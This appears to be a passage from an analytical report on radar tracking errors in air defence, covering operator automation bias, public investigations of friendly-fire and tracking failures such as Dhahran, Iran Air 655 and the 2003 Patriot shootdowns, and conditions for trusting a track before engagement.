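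The Army tested three prototypes of Patriot's new radar from July to December 2024, and had to depart from the approved plan because of limitations in the radar and the test range. According to DOT&E's *Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor (LTAMDS)*, the tests produced enough data to assess the radar against aircraft and similar targets. They provided no information on its effectiveness against ballistic missiles, because DOT&E judged the accreditation of the simulation invalid for the test. Four more flight tests in 2025 didn't count towards the assessment because they took place in a non-operational setting.

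The two public articles describe the conditions the testers covered, but neither gives a rate of lost tracks, a count of swaps or a comparison of the trackers' stated errors with their actual errors. DOT&E puts its detailed findings in classified reports, which may include these figures.

GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, has urged the Pentagon to change how it tests, including by testing repeatedly during development and using digital twins, which are detailed computer models of a particular system. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly with five. Simulation would add trials cheaply, but the results would still depend on how well the simulated opponent matches a real one.

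Combat tests trackers against real opponents. In fiscal year 2025, American radars tracked Iranian and Houthi missiles in raids on Israel, and DOT&E calls the Missile Defense Agency's analysis of such events highly valuable. Combat records have gaps too, because nobody controls the conditions and the targets' true positions are often unknown. DOT&E also lacks access to the Army data it would need to assess the performance of Patriot, which has been defending Ukraine against Russian attacks.

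## How do track errors distort what operators believe?

Evaluators judge a track by comparing it with the aircraft's true position. Operators can't do that, because the track is usually the only information on the screen about that aircraft. They therefore usually come to believe whatever errors the track contains.

### Three levels of awareness

The standard account of situational awareness, which the human-factors engineer Mica Endsley gave in 1995, has three levels: perceiving what is present, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. An operator at a screen relies largely on tracks for all three.

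At the first level, the operator uses the symbols to see how many aircraft there are and where they are. A lost track hides an aircraft, and a split track adds one that doesn't exist. At the second level, the operator works out what each aircraft is and what it is doing from its label, height, speed and heading. A wrong label can make an airliner look like a threat even if its position is exact.

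An operator's projection of where an aircraft will go depends on the velocity estimate, which many displays draw as a line ahead of the symbol. On the second scan of the airliner's turn, the aircraft had turned 24 degrees, but the tight filter's track had turned only about 3. If the aircraft then flew straight for a minute at 125 m/s, it would end up about 2.7 kilometres from where the line pointed.

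A track swap does not affect perception, the first level of situation awareness, because both aircraft are where the symbols show them. It corrupts comprehension, the second level, because an operator who reasons correctly from the wrong label still reaches the wrong conclusion.

### Pictures built from several radars

Military operators often see tracks from other ships, aircraft and ground stations as well as their own. *Navy Interoperability*, an article from CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, describes a hypothetical scenario in which a destroyer, a radar aircraft and a fighter all track the same jet. Each display gives it a different position, course or identity, one shows it as two aircraft, and none of the officers knows that the displays differ. CNA calls the scenario "incredibly common".

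Misaligned sensors can make one aircraft appear as two. If a ship's radar is one degree out in bearing, an aircraft 100 kilometres away appears 1.7 kilometres to one side of its true position. If a second ship is tracking the same aircraft and receives this track, its system may fail to match the two because they are too far apart, and display both.

Misalignment can also move a label to the wrong aircraft. Suppose aircraft X and Y fly 1.7 kilometres apart, and misalignment shifts all of the first ship's tracks in the direction from X to Y, so that its track of X lands on the second ship's track of Y. A system that matches tracks by position joins those two and leaves the other two separate, so two aircraft appear as three. If the first ship had identified X as an airliner, Y now carries that label.

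Miller and David, in *Battle Group Gridlock Demonstration* (1981), warned that duplicate tracks could lead a fleet to use too many weapons against one target, and that merged tracks could lead it to use too few. In the naval system of the time, crews estimated alignment corrections only every 30 to 45 minutes, or when they noticed a large error on the display, and the alignment drifted between corrections. Operators could see the correction values but had no way to judge whether they were right.

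Late reports have a similar effect. If a track arrives ten seconds late and the receiving system treats it as current, an airliner flying at 125 m/s appears 1,250 metres behind its true position. The system can project the old position forward, which works in straight flight, but if the aircraft has started the 3-degree turn in the meantime, the projection is still about 330 metres off.

The SIAP System Engineering Task Force's *Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP) Attributes Version 2.0* (2003), a US military report, defines separate measures for duplicate tracks on one object, spurious tracks that match no object, and how often an object's track number changes. If a ship tracks an aircraft for an hour under four successive numbers, the rate is three changes an hour. People and computers attach information to the track number, including the object's identity, and that information may not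 carry over when the number changes.

Closely spaced aircraft can also swap track numbers and identities if the tracks are not accurate enough. The report scores identification in three ways. It is complete if every tracked object has an identity, correct if every object has the right one, and clear if no object has the right identity on one track and a wrong one on another. A picture with the wrong identity on every aircraft would score 100% for completeness and 0% for correctness.

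Another measure, commonality, compares the participants' pictures with one another, so every ship could have the same wrong label for a track and still score 100%. An officer who sees the same track on another ship's display may take that as confirmation, although both displays may be showing a report from the same radar.

Civil air traffic systems that combine several radars face some of the same problems. Gertz (2002) assessed commercial trackers of this kind partly on how quickly they recovered from a wrong match and how well they coped with sensor biases.

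CNA reports that its research helped lead to a new track-matching algorithm in the 1990s, and that nearly all American and allied weapon systems now use it. New problems have appeared as forces connect more systems. GAO's *Defense Command and Control*, published in April 2025, found that the Pentagon still lacked the comprehensive framework it needed to make further progress on sharing data for faster decisions.

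### What the symbol leaves out

A filter smooths out radar errors, so the symbol moves steadily across the screen even when the estimate is poor. The scale of the display also hides errors. If a screen 1,000 pixels wide covers 100 kilometres, a symbol 16 pixels across covers 1.6 kilometres. The tight filter's stated error in straight flight, 33 metres, is a third of a pixel. When the tracker dropped the turning airliner, the track was 1.6 kilometres from the aircraft, or one symbol's width. Two aircraft 200 metres apart would be two pixels apart, and their symbols would overlap almost completely.

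An operator can zoom in on only a few tracks at a time, and even then a symbol usually looks the same whether the crew confirmed its label a minute ago or an hour ago. The computer holds the covariance and makes most of the decisions that depend on it, such as the size of the gate, without showing the operator.

### How people supervise automation

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system. This bias can lead a person to act on wrong output, such as by accepting a wrong label, which is an error of commission. It can also lead a person to make an error of omission, failing to act because the system gave no warning, such as by overlooking an aircraft that has no track.

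Research on complacency, a related problem, started from experiments on monitoring. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people used a flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They did a manual tracking task and managed fuel while an automated routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to notice when the routine missed one. For some people the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low, while for others its reliability alternated every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people with the alternating one. When monitoring was their only task, people noticed failures very efficiently with either routine.

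A tracker is probably closer to the constant routine, and its operators usually have other work. Operators may also lose the skill or knowledge to take over. A meta-analysis cited in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* found that as automation took over more of a task, workload fell and routine performance improved, but situational awareness declined and people did worse when the automation failed. Operators of the system Miller and David described still tracked radar targets by hand, which kept them in contact with the raw radar returns.

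*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a military task. Each person had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft whether it belonged to their own country or to an adversary. They then usually received advice, described as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. They changed it in 23% of the rounds with advice.

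With AI advice, people's estimated chance of changing their answer was 20% for those with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Other influences were small. Harder rounds raised the chance by about 3.5 percentage points, and describing the AI as extensively tested raised it by about 1.7.

These figures measure how much people rely on advice, but they don't show whether people rely on it too much, since changing an answer is sensible if the advice is better. In practice rounds, participants were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. But the advice was no better, because the experimenters made it right in half of the rounds.

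*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) looked at wrong advice separately. The researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people of similar age from the earlier survey. They used the easier rounds, in which the image contained enough information to find the right answer.

| | Public | Cadets |
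| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, estimated share of rounds with wrong advice | 18% | 8% |

Kahn and colleagues emphasise the second row, but the third is more relevant to someone facing a bad track. Even the third row understates the problem, because only people who first answered correctly can be talked out of a right answer. If participants were as accurate as they were in practice, wrong advice overturned about one in three right answers from the public and one in nine from the cadets.

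Military training may explain the difference between the groups, but the study can't establish this. The cadets took the survey in 2025 and the public in 2022, and the cadets were better at the task from the start, although the difference between the groups remained after adjusting for practice scores. The study reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. That figure probably overstates distrust, because the counts suggest it includes people whose first answer already matched the advice.

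Professionals doing their own work may be less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and none in four others. All four had experts do tasks from their own field, and among the nine, the evidence was much weaker in the studies that did the same. Many participants in the remaining studies were online workers with little reason to check the AI's answer.

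Other conditions of air defence probably have the opposite effect. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* found that people sought automated help more, and followed it more, when the task was difficult. A review quoted by Kahn and colleagues found more errors from automation bias when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The advice in the aircraft experiments was wrong half the time, whereas a tracker is nearly always right, so the experiments may understate how readily operators accept its mistakes. Time pressure increased reliance on automation in some experiments and reduced it in others, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology.

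### Could a person catch the error?

Keeping a person in the loop protects against tracking errors only if that person can tell when a track is wrong. Participants in the aircraft experiments could tell because they saw the wings and tail in the picture, but an operator looking at a track often has no such evidence.

| Error | What the screen shows | What would reveal it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Track coasting after a turn | A marked symbol, moving straight on | The radar's own detections, off to one side |
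| Track following clutter | An ordinary symbol | A second sensor that finds nothing there |
| Track swap | Two ordinary symbols with exchanged labels | A transponder code, radio contact or visual sighting after the swap |
| One aircraft shown as two | Two symbols moving together | Detections from one radar, before any merging |
| Two aircraft shown as one | An ordinary symbol | A sensor precise enough to separate them |
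| Misaligned radar | Ordinary symbols, all shifted | An aircraft whose position is known |

Only the first and fourth errors leave a sign that an attentive operator could notice from the tracks alone. The others raise the omission problem again, which the aircraft experiments couldn't test because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias has led people in aviation and monitoring tasks to overlook problems that an automated system failed to flag.

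Finding independent evidence takes time, and an air-defence crew has less of it than an air traffic controller. If a controller doubts a label and asks the pilot for the 30-degree turn that the American manual describes, the turn takes ten seconds at 3 degrees per second, and the radio call and the tracker's lag might bring the total to half a minute. Checking 20 aircraft one after another would take ten minutes, and at 125 m/s each would fly 75 kilometres in that time. A track could also swap again after its check.

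When errors are rare, most of the labels an operator questions may also turn out to be correct. Suppose one label in 1,000 is wrong, and an operator catches 90% of the wrong labels but also doubts 5% of the right ones. The operator would question about 51 of every 1,000 tracks, and on average fewer than one of those would have a wrong label. A busy crew that so rarely found an error might well stop checking. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* describes a similar situation in searches for threats on the sea floor, where operators often inspect entire sets of sonar data without finding a threat.

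Operators are more useful when they have information the tracker lacks, such as that an airliner is due on that route or that a friendly aircraft reported a broken transponder. They may also notice that something labelled as an airliner is flying faster than any airliner can. These checks work best when the error produces something implausible, which a swap between two similar jets doesn't. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

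### Showing the uncertainty

Some displays already show part of the uncertainty, for example with an X on a coasting track or the military identity categories "pending" and "unknown". The alignment system that Miller and David were developing would measure and display the quality of the alignment. A fuller display could draw the covariance as an ellipse around each symbol.

There is little direct evidence on whether an ellipse would improve decisions about tracks, and the indirect evidence is mixed. The West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when told that the source of the advice had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told it was still being tested. Among matched members of the public, the figures were almost equal, at 11.7% and 11.4%. So telling people how reliable a source is can influence them, but perhaps only if they have the training to use that information.

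Uncertainty can also make people act less cautiously. In *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, a 2024 study of about 80 military personnel, participants decided whether to shoot at figures they had to recognise by their camouflage. When the patterns were only 65% clear, participants were somewhat worse at telling friend from enemy and considerably more inclined to shoot. With other factors separated out, clarity accounted for 6% of the variation in how well they told the two apart and 30% of the variation in how inclined they were to shoot. An ellipse or a warning might work differently from an unclear image, but designers can't assume that an operator who sees more uncertainty will hold fire.

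An ellipse would also mislead operators in the cases that matter most, because it shows the filter's estimate of its error, not the actual error. The tight filter's ellipse would stay small as the airliner turned away from it. An IMM filter's ellipse would widen during the turn, giving a better warning, but neither ellipse would reveal a swap.

It would be useful to show operators the probability that each identity label is still on the right aircraft. If each close pass with another aircraft carries a 2% chance of swapping the labels, a label that was certain at the start has a 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, chance of being right after ten passes with different aircraft. Trackers that consider several possible associations already calculate much of what this estimate needs. Operators could then use their limited time to check the least certain labels.

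## What happened when real systems acted on bad tracks?

In a few cases, a weapon or vehicle acted on wrong information about a track. Official investigators then worked out, mostly from recordings, which step had failed. The failed step could be the filter's prediction, the matching of detections to tracks, the identity assigned to a track, or the picture shared by several units.

### Dhahran, 1991

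On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery, a mobile air-defence unit with its own radar and interceptors, was protecting the nearby air base but never fired. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the battery failed to fire because of the way its computer kept time.

Patriot's radar first searched its whole beam. When it detected something that resembled a Scud, the computer used the object's velocity and the time of the last detection to predict where it would be next. The radar then processed only the range gate, a slice of its range around that point. A detection inside the gate confirmed the target, and the system ignored everything outside it.

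The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. To predict a target's position, the computer converted the count to seconds with 24 bits of precision. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, so the conversion lost about a ten-millionth of a second per tick. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the error had reached a third of a second, long enough for a Scud to travel several hundred metres.

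| Hours since the last restart | Clock error | Shift of the range gate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0034 s | 7 m |
| 8 | 0.0275 s | 55 m |
| 20 | 0.0687 s | 137 m |
| 48 | 0.1648 s | 330 m |
| 100 | 0.3433 s | 687 m |

Patriot officials told GAO that the system could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50%. GAO estimated that this happened after about 20 hours. If 137 metres is half the gate, the gate was about 275 metres deep, and after 100 hours its centre was two and a half gate depths from the missile. GAO's distances imply a target speed of about 2,000 m/s, but elsewhere it gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 mph, or about 1,680 m/s. At that speed, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres, which would still put the missile far outside the gate.

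The airliner in the earlier examples left its gate because it turned. At Dhahran the missile flew as expected, but an arithmetic error moved the gate away from it. No choice of process noise would have fixed this, because the motion model was not at fault.

The Army knew about the drift two weeks before the attack. On 11 February it received Israeli data showing a 20% shift after eight hours. Officials assumed that other crews did not run their systems for that long, since the Army had designed Patriot to operate for only a few hours at one site. They still wrote a correction and released it on 16 February. On 21 February they warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Switching the system off and on, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock.

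The computer failed to track the Scud, so the crew had nothing to engage, and no one at the battery made a wrong decision about it.

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road away from a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. Fortune (2019) reported from the investigators' findings that the car's radar detected her about 5.6 seconds before the impact, which at 40 mph is 100 metres away. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then changed the classification several times, and failed to predict that her path would cross the car's.

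The software used an object's classification to estimate where it was going, as the investigators' *Vehicle Automation Report* explains. According to the final report of the NTSB, the American transport safety board, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), each time the classification changed as Herzberg walked across the road, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It expected a newly classified vehicle to continue along its lane, and it treated an object classified as "other" as stationary.

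A simple calculation shows how much information this threw away. Suppose a sensor reports a pedestrian's position ten times a second with an error of 10 centimetres. Two successive reports give the walking speed to within about 1.4 m/s, an error roughly as large as the speed itself. Twenty reports, covering about two seconds, give it to within 0.04 m/s. A tracker that keeps restarting therefore can't tell a person who is crossing from one who is standing still, even though a constant walking pace is about the easiest motion to track.

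The designers had also left out the situation itself. Fortune quotes the finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

The NTSB found that the software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held back hard braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in to limit false alarms. The safety driver was supposed to take over, but she was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety procedures as a contributing factor.

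The software made the decisions until the last moment, and the person supervising it added no protection. The faulty step was the link between classification and prediction, and neither component had to be badly wrong by itself. A filter that kept its history would probably have predicted the crossing despite the changing labels, and a stable label would have let the software keep its history.

### Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

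On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and Bandar Abbas was both a military and a civil airfield.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the official inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, had second-by-second recordings from Aegis, the ship's combat system. They show a good track. The radar detected the airliner at 47 nautical miles, shortly after take-off, and followed it for seven minutes as it climbed steadily to 13,500 feet, where two missiles hit it. The airliner sent a civil transponder code throughout. Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data.

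The ship's crew misidentified the airliner about three minutes after take-off. An operator had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and sent it an identification query. The equipment accepted replies only from a region around the selected place, and that region did not follow the track. The operator left it over the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. A military aircraft on the ground probably answered the query, and unusual atmospheric conditions carried its signal to the ship. The operator attributed the reply to the airliner. The reply matched a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, so the operator announced an F-14.

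This was an association error of the kind described earlier, except that a person made it. One aircraft's reply was attached to another's track because the gate was in the wrong place. The computer did not make the same mistake; its file for the airliner contained only the civil code.

The crew also told the captain that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although the recordings show it climbing. Fogarty's team considered whether the officer who made the reports had read out the shrinking range and others had heard it as altitude, or whether he had confused the two numbers himself. Navy medical specialists suggested that stress had led him to distort what he saw to fit the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". Several of the crew remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, a height the airliner's wreckage fell through 33 seconds after the missiles hit.

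#### Did a reassigned track number mislead the crew?

Another well-known explanation involves a reused track number. The Vincennes first reported the airliner to other ships as track 4474. The frigate USS Sides, which was tracking the same aircraft, had called it 4131, and the Vincennes's system adopted that number. In *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018), who directs the Navy's history office, writes that the computers then gave 4474 to an American jet that was descending towards its carrier over the Gulf of Oman. When the captain, Will Rogers, asked about 4474, he was told it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet but not of the airliner.

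The recordings partly support this account. Between 06:52 and 06:53, about two minutes before the launch, an operator on the Vincennes opened the file for track 4474 for five seconds. The file showed an aircraft 110 nautical miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Two of the crew later remembered the supposed F-14 flying at 445 or 450 knots, which is much closer to that aircraft's speed than to the airliner's speed of about 380 knots. The remembered altitude, however, fits the falling wreckage.

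Fogarty's report does not blame the number change. It concludes that no track crossover occurred on the data link, because no two aircraft shared the number 4131 during the engagement. That finding seems sound, but it does not rule out that someone was still using the old number.

An article from the U.S. Naval Institute raises a stronger objection. Rogers claimed that the reappearance of 4474 contributed to his decision, and that the number came back on the screen when the airliner was about 20 miles away. But he had already announced that he would shoot if the aircraft came within that distance, so the second track cannot explain his original intention. It could still have influenced the final order, because he held his fire at 20 miles and decided only about a minute later, when the aircraft was within 15 miles.

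The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the reports of a descent mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that this report alone had settled the matter. On the published evidence, the misattached reply is a well-supported cause, while the reassigned number is only a plausible one.

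#### People decided at every step

Captain Rogers, who gave the order, had less than four minutes between the first warning and his decision. The task force commander, aboard another ship, had agreed to the engagement but had no usable live data link to check the report. One officer on the Vincennes suggested that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge it. The crew had looked at the airline schedule, but the flight was 27 minutes late.

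The Sides was 18 miles away and shared its track data with the Vincennes. The data was correct on both ships, but their captains reached opposite conclusions from it. David Carlson, captain of the Sides, saw an aircraft that was slow, climbing and sending no radar signals, and judged it harmless. He told the Naval Institute's author that he did not challenge Rogers because he assumed the more advanced ship had information he didn't.

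### Patriot and friendly aircraft, 2003

By the Iraq war of 2003, Patriot could both track and classify targets. On the night of 22 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to its base, killing both crew. The British inquiry's summary, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), does not suggest that the radar had the aircraft in the wrong place, and the track was accurate enough for the interceptor to hit it.

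The Patriot computer identified missiles partly by their flight profile and partly by the absence of a friendly reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, had to cover many types from around the world, so they were very broad. When the Tornado began its descent towards the airfield, its flight profile met these criteria. The battery queried the aircraft and received no answer. The system then displayed it to the crew as a missile coming straight at them, and they had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

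The British board listed eight contributory factors, several of which would have caused no harm without the others:

- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that did not trigger a warning in the cockpit.
- The battery could have queried the aircraft with a second, simpler code, but nobody had loaded the codes for it.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture.
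- Its training taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed existing procedures. The British board also blamed the computer's broad missile criteria. The two accounts don't contradict each other, but a missing transponder reply is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile.

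The board also found that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The Tornado's manoeuvre, a descent, therefore contributed by briefly putting it in the wrong category, and the crew fired during that time. The filter was still tracking the aircraft well.

On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 near Karbala, killing its pilot. According to the official summary, as given in a news account reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the centre that coordinated air defence, which also designated the flight path as a missile track. If the centre used the same track data, its agreement added no independent evidence.

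The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It described the system as largely automatic, with operators trained to trust its software. That design suits a heavy missile attack, when a crew has no time to consider each target. But in Iraq, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or some 4,600 per missile. If the software mistook one in 4,600 friendly flights for a missile, crews would see about as many false missiles as real ones.

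The real rate of shootdowns was lower, at two in 41,000 flights, or one in 20,500. By the three-over-n rule, evaluators would need about 61,000 flights without a loss to show that the rate was below that. The coalition flew fewer flights than that in the whole campaign, so no realistic trial beforehand could have measured the risk.

The board listed three main shortfalls: an identification system that performed very poorly, weak links between air-defence systems, and Patriot's automatic operation. It noted that the military was far from being able to match tracks reliably between sensors. It also warned that the data were often too thin to establish exact causes. For the F/A-18, the published material supports the view that the aircraft was misclassified but doesn't show why. The board's recommendations included giving operators more control.

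### USS Gettysburg, 2024

On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18F over the Red Sea and nearly hit another friendly aircraft. The F/A-18F belonged to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, which was in the same strike group as the cruiser. Nobody died or suffered a major injury.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists three contributors to the misidentification: too few chances for the cruiser to train with the rest of the group, a lack of cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" aboard the ship. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for crew members speaking up, and persisting, when they think someone is making a mistake. The Vincennes had a similar problem in 1988, when an officer's doubt that the aircraft was an F-14 was acknowledged with a raised hand and taken no further.

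The summary describes a misidentification and attributes the decision to the ship's crew. It does not mention how the jets appeared on the cruiser's screens, or whether the data link and the identification equipment were working. It covers the case in only one paragraph, so these omissions are not evidence that the equipment worked or that the tracker was at fault.

### Three cases from 2026

There is much less evidence about three recent incidents. In March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* reports that they were "mistakenly" shot down and that all the pilots ejected safely. There appears to be no published investigation, and the mistake could have been a wrong label, a swapped track, a warning that never arrived or a misjudgement by a crew with good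 data.

In July a Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, reportedly used software to choose its own target. If so, it meets this report's definition of an autonomous weapon system, but it may still have followed its target accurately. To establish a tracking failure, investigators would need a record of what the software selected and what the drone then followed, and nobody appears to have published one.

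The newest case is an American F-16 that crashed near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. Pitas and Lang (2026), in *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*, report that the military preliminarily attributed the crash to "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. The pilot ejected and survived. Iranian forces had been launching drones and missiles towards ships and American units in the area. A full investigation is under way.

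CBS News explains that the Pentagon has just adopted "incorrect targeting" as its standard replacement for "friendly fire". The phrase therefore shows only that one American aircraft hit another, not whether a sensor, a data link, a label or a pilot's judgement was at fault.

### Where the chain broke

| Case | Position track | What failed | Who or what decided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Accurate | Identity: another aircraft's reply on the airliner's track, false reports of a descent, and possibly an old track number | The captain, with his commander's agreement |
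| Dhahran, 1991 | Lost | Prediction: a clock error moved the gate | The computer, by not tracking the missile |
| Tornado, 2003 | Accurate enough to hit | Identity: broad missile criteria and no friendly reply | The crew, acting on the computer's classification |
| F/A-18, 2003 | No published fault | Identity: classified as a missile, cause unclear | The battery, after its coordination centre also labelled the jet a missile |
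| Tempe, 2018 | Detected, but its history discarded | The link between classification and prediction | The software, with an inattentive supervisor |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | No published fault | Identity | The ship's crew |
| F-15Es, March 2026 | Unknown | No published finding | Unknown |
| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Unknown | No published finding | Reportedly the drone's software |
| F-16, December 2026 | Unknown | Preliminary finding only | Another American aircraft |

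Of the six cases with an official explanation, only Dhahran was purely a tracking failure, caused by a rounding error. Tempe was partly one. In none of the six did investigators find that a target had turned too sharply for the tracking filter to follow, which is the problem most research on manoeuvring targets addresses. Better motion models would probably not have prevented any of these deaths.

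Identification failed in the other four cases. In each, the system tracked a real aircraft accurately enough for a missile to reach it, or nearly reach it. This is partly to be expected, because a weapon rarely hits the wrong aircraft unless something has tracked that aircraft accurately. None of the inquiries covered here found a track swap. The closest case is the reassigned track number on the Vincennes, where the number may have moved to a different track while each track stayed on its own aircraft.

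A person gave the order in all the explained shootdowns. This supports human control less than it may seem to, because those people mostly acted on a classification they could not check in the time available. More than a year after the Tornado's crew died, the British board published its finding that the computer would probably have corrected itself.

#### Cases that nobody investigates

These cases are a poor sample of how trackers fail. Governments investigate when their own side or civilians die. Dhahran, for example, is public because the missile that got through killed 28 soldiers. When a filter loses a manoeuvring enemy aircraft, usually nobody fires or the missile misses. If the military studies the event at all, it has good reasons not to publish. The table would therefore contain few pure filter failures even if they were common.

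The fault at Dhahran came to light only because Israeli crews had recorded their data. GAO notes that Patriot had no built-in recorder. American commanders had portable recorders but chose not to use them because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Without the Israeli recordings, the Army might have treated the failure to intercept the Scud as an ordinary miss.

Short-lived errors leave even less trace. If the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had waited and the label had changed, there would have been no accident and no inquiry. There is no public count of how often Patriot classified a friendly aircraft as a missile for a few seconds in 2003 and then corrected itself. Such a count would measure the system's reliability better than the two shootdowns do.

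Successes are also under-recorded, but some figures exist. The Defense Science Board judged that Patriot succeeded against eight of the nine ballistic missiles it engaged in 2003, and probably against the ninth. The U.S. Department of Defense inquiry into the Vincennes shootdown found that American ships in the region had challenged aircraft by radio 150 times in the month before it. They challenged Iranian military aircraft 125 times and airliners only twice, although well over a thousand commercial flights crossed the area every week.

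In one incident, on 8 June 1988, the frigate USS Halyburton challenged a British Airways flight landing at Dubai and directed it to turn. The pilot complied, and the turn led to a near miss with another airliner. The inquiry has a record of the incident because Dubai's air traffic controllers filed a formal protest.

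## When is a track good enough to justify an engagement?

The crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 fired on the basis of a label that the computer would probably have corrected if they had waited. A weapon also takes time to arrive, and in that time the target moves, the tracker keeps matching detections to tracks, and other people may come near. The conditions for relying on a track therefore have to hold when the weapon strikes, not only when someone decides to fire.

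### Four conditions

- The object exists. The track is neither false nor split.
- The track is still on the object. It hasn't moved to clutter or to another object.
- The identity is right. The label belongs to the object that the track follows now, and that object still has the status that made it a target.
- The surroundings haven't changed. Nobody has come close enough for the weapon to harm them unexpectedly.

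If a weapon takes 20 seconds to arrive and no new detections come in, the turning airliner of the earlier examples could be 1.3 kilometres from its predicted position by then. Regular detections prevent most of that error, but the last condition can still fail. In 20 seconds a pedestrian can walk 30 metres and a car at 50 km/h can travel 280 metres, and the tracker can warn only of those its sensors detect.

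All four conditions have to hold at the same time. If each has a 95% chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is about 81% if they fail independently, and it can be as low as 80% if they don't. To be 99% sure that all four hold without knowing how the failures are related, a designer has to keep the sum of the four failure probabilities at or below 1%. A tracker's covariance is relevant only to the second condition, and it can be inaccurate.

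The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, sets a similar test in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Whoever activates an autonomous weapon has to be satisfied that every strike it might make will be lawful when it happens, whatever triggers it. Because that person doesn't choose the particular target, the relevant interval runs from activation to strike, which may be hours instead of 20 seconds.

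### How a label decays

Identity is the easiest of the four conditions to lose without noticing, because a swap leaves both tracks looking healthy. A simple model shows how fast it goes. Two similar objects move near each other, and someone has correctly identified one of them. From time to time they come so close that the tracker may exchange them, with probability p each time. Let q be the probability that the label is right. After the next ambiguous moment, the label is right if it was right before and the tracks didn't swap, or if it was wrong before and a second swap put it back:

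q_next = q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = p + (1 − 2p)q.

Subtracting one half from both sides shows that the gap between q and one half shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2p each time. Starting from certainty, the probability after n ambiguous moments is

q_n = (1 + (1 − 2p)ⁿ)/2.

With p at 1% and n at 30, the chance that the label is correct is (1 + 0.98³⁰)/2, or 77%. The chance of at least one swap is 26%, but in about 3% of all cases an even number of swaps restores the label.

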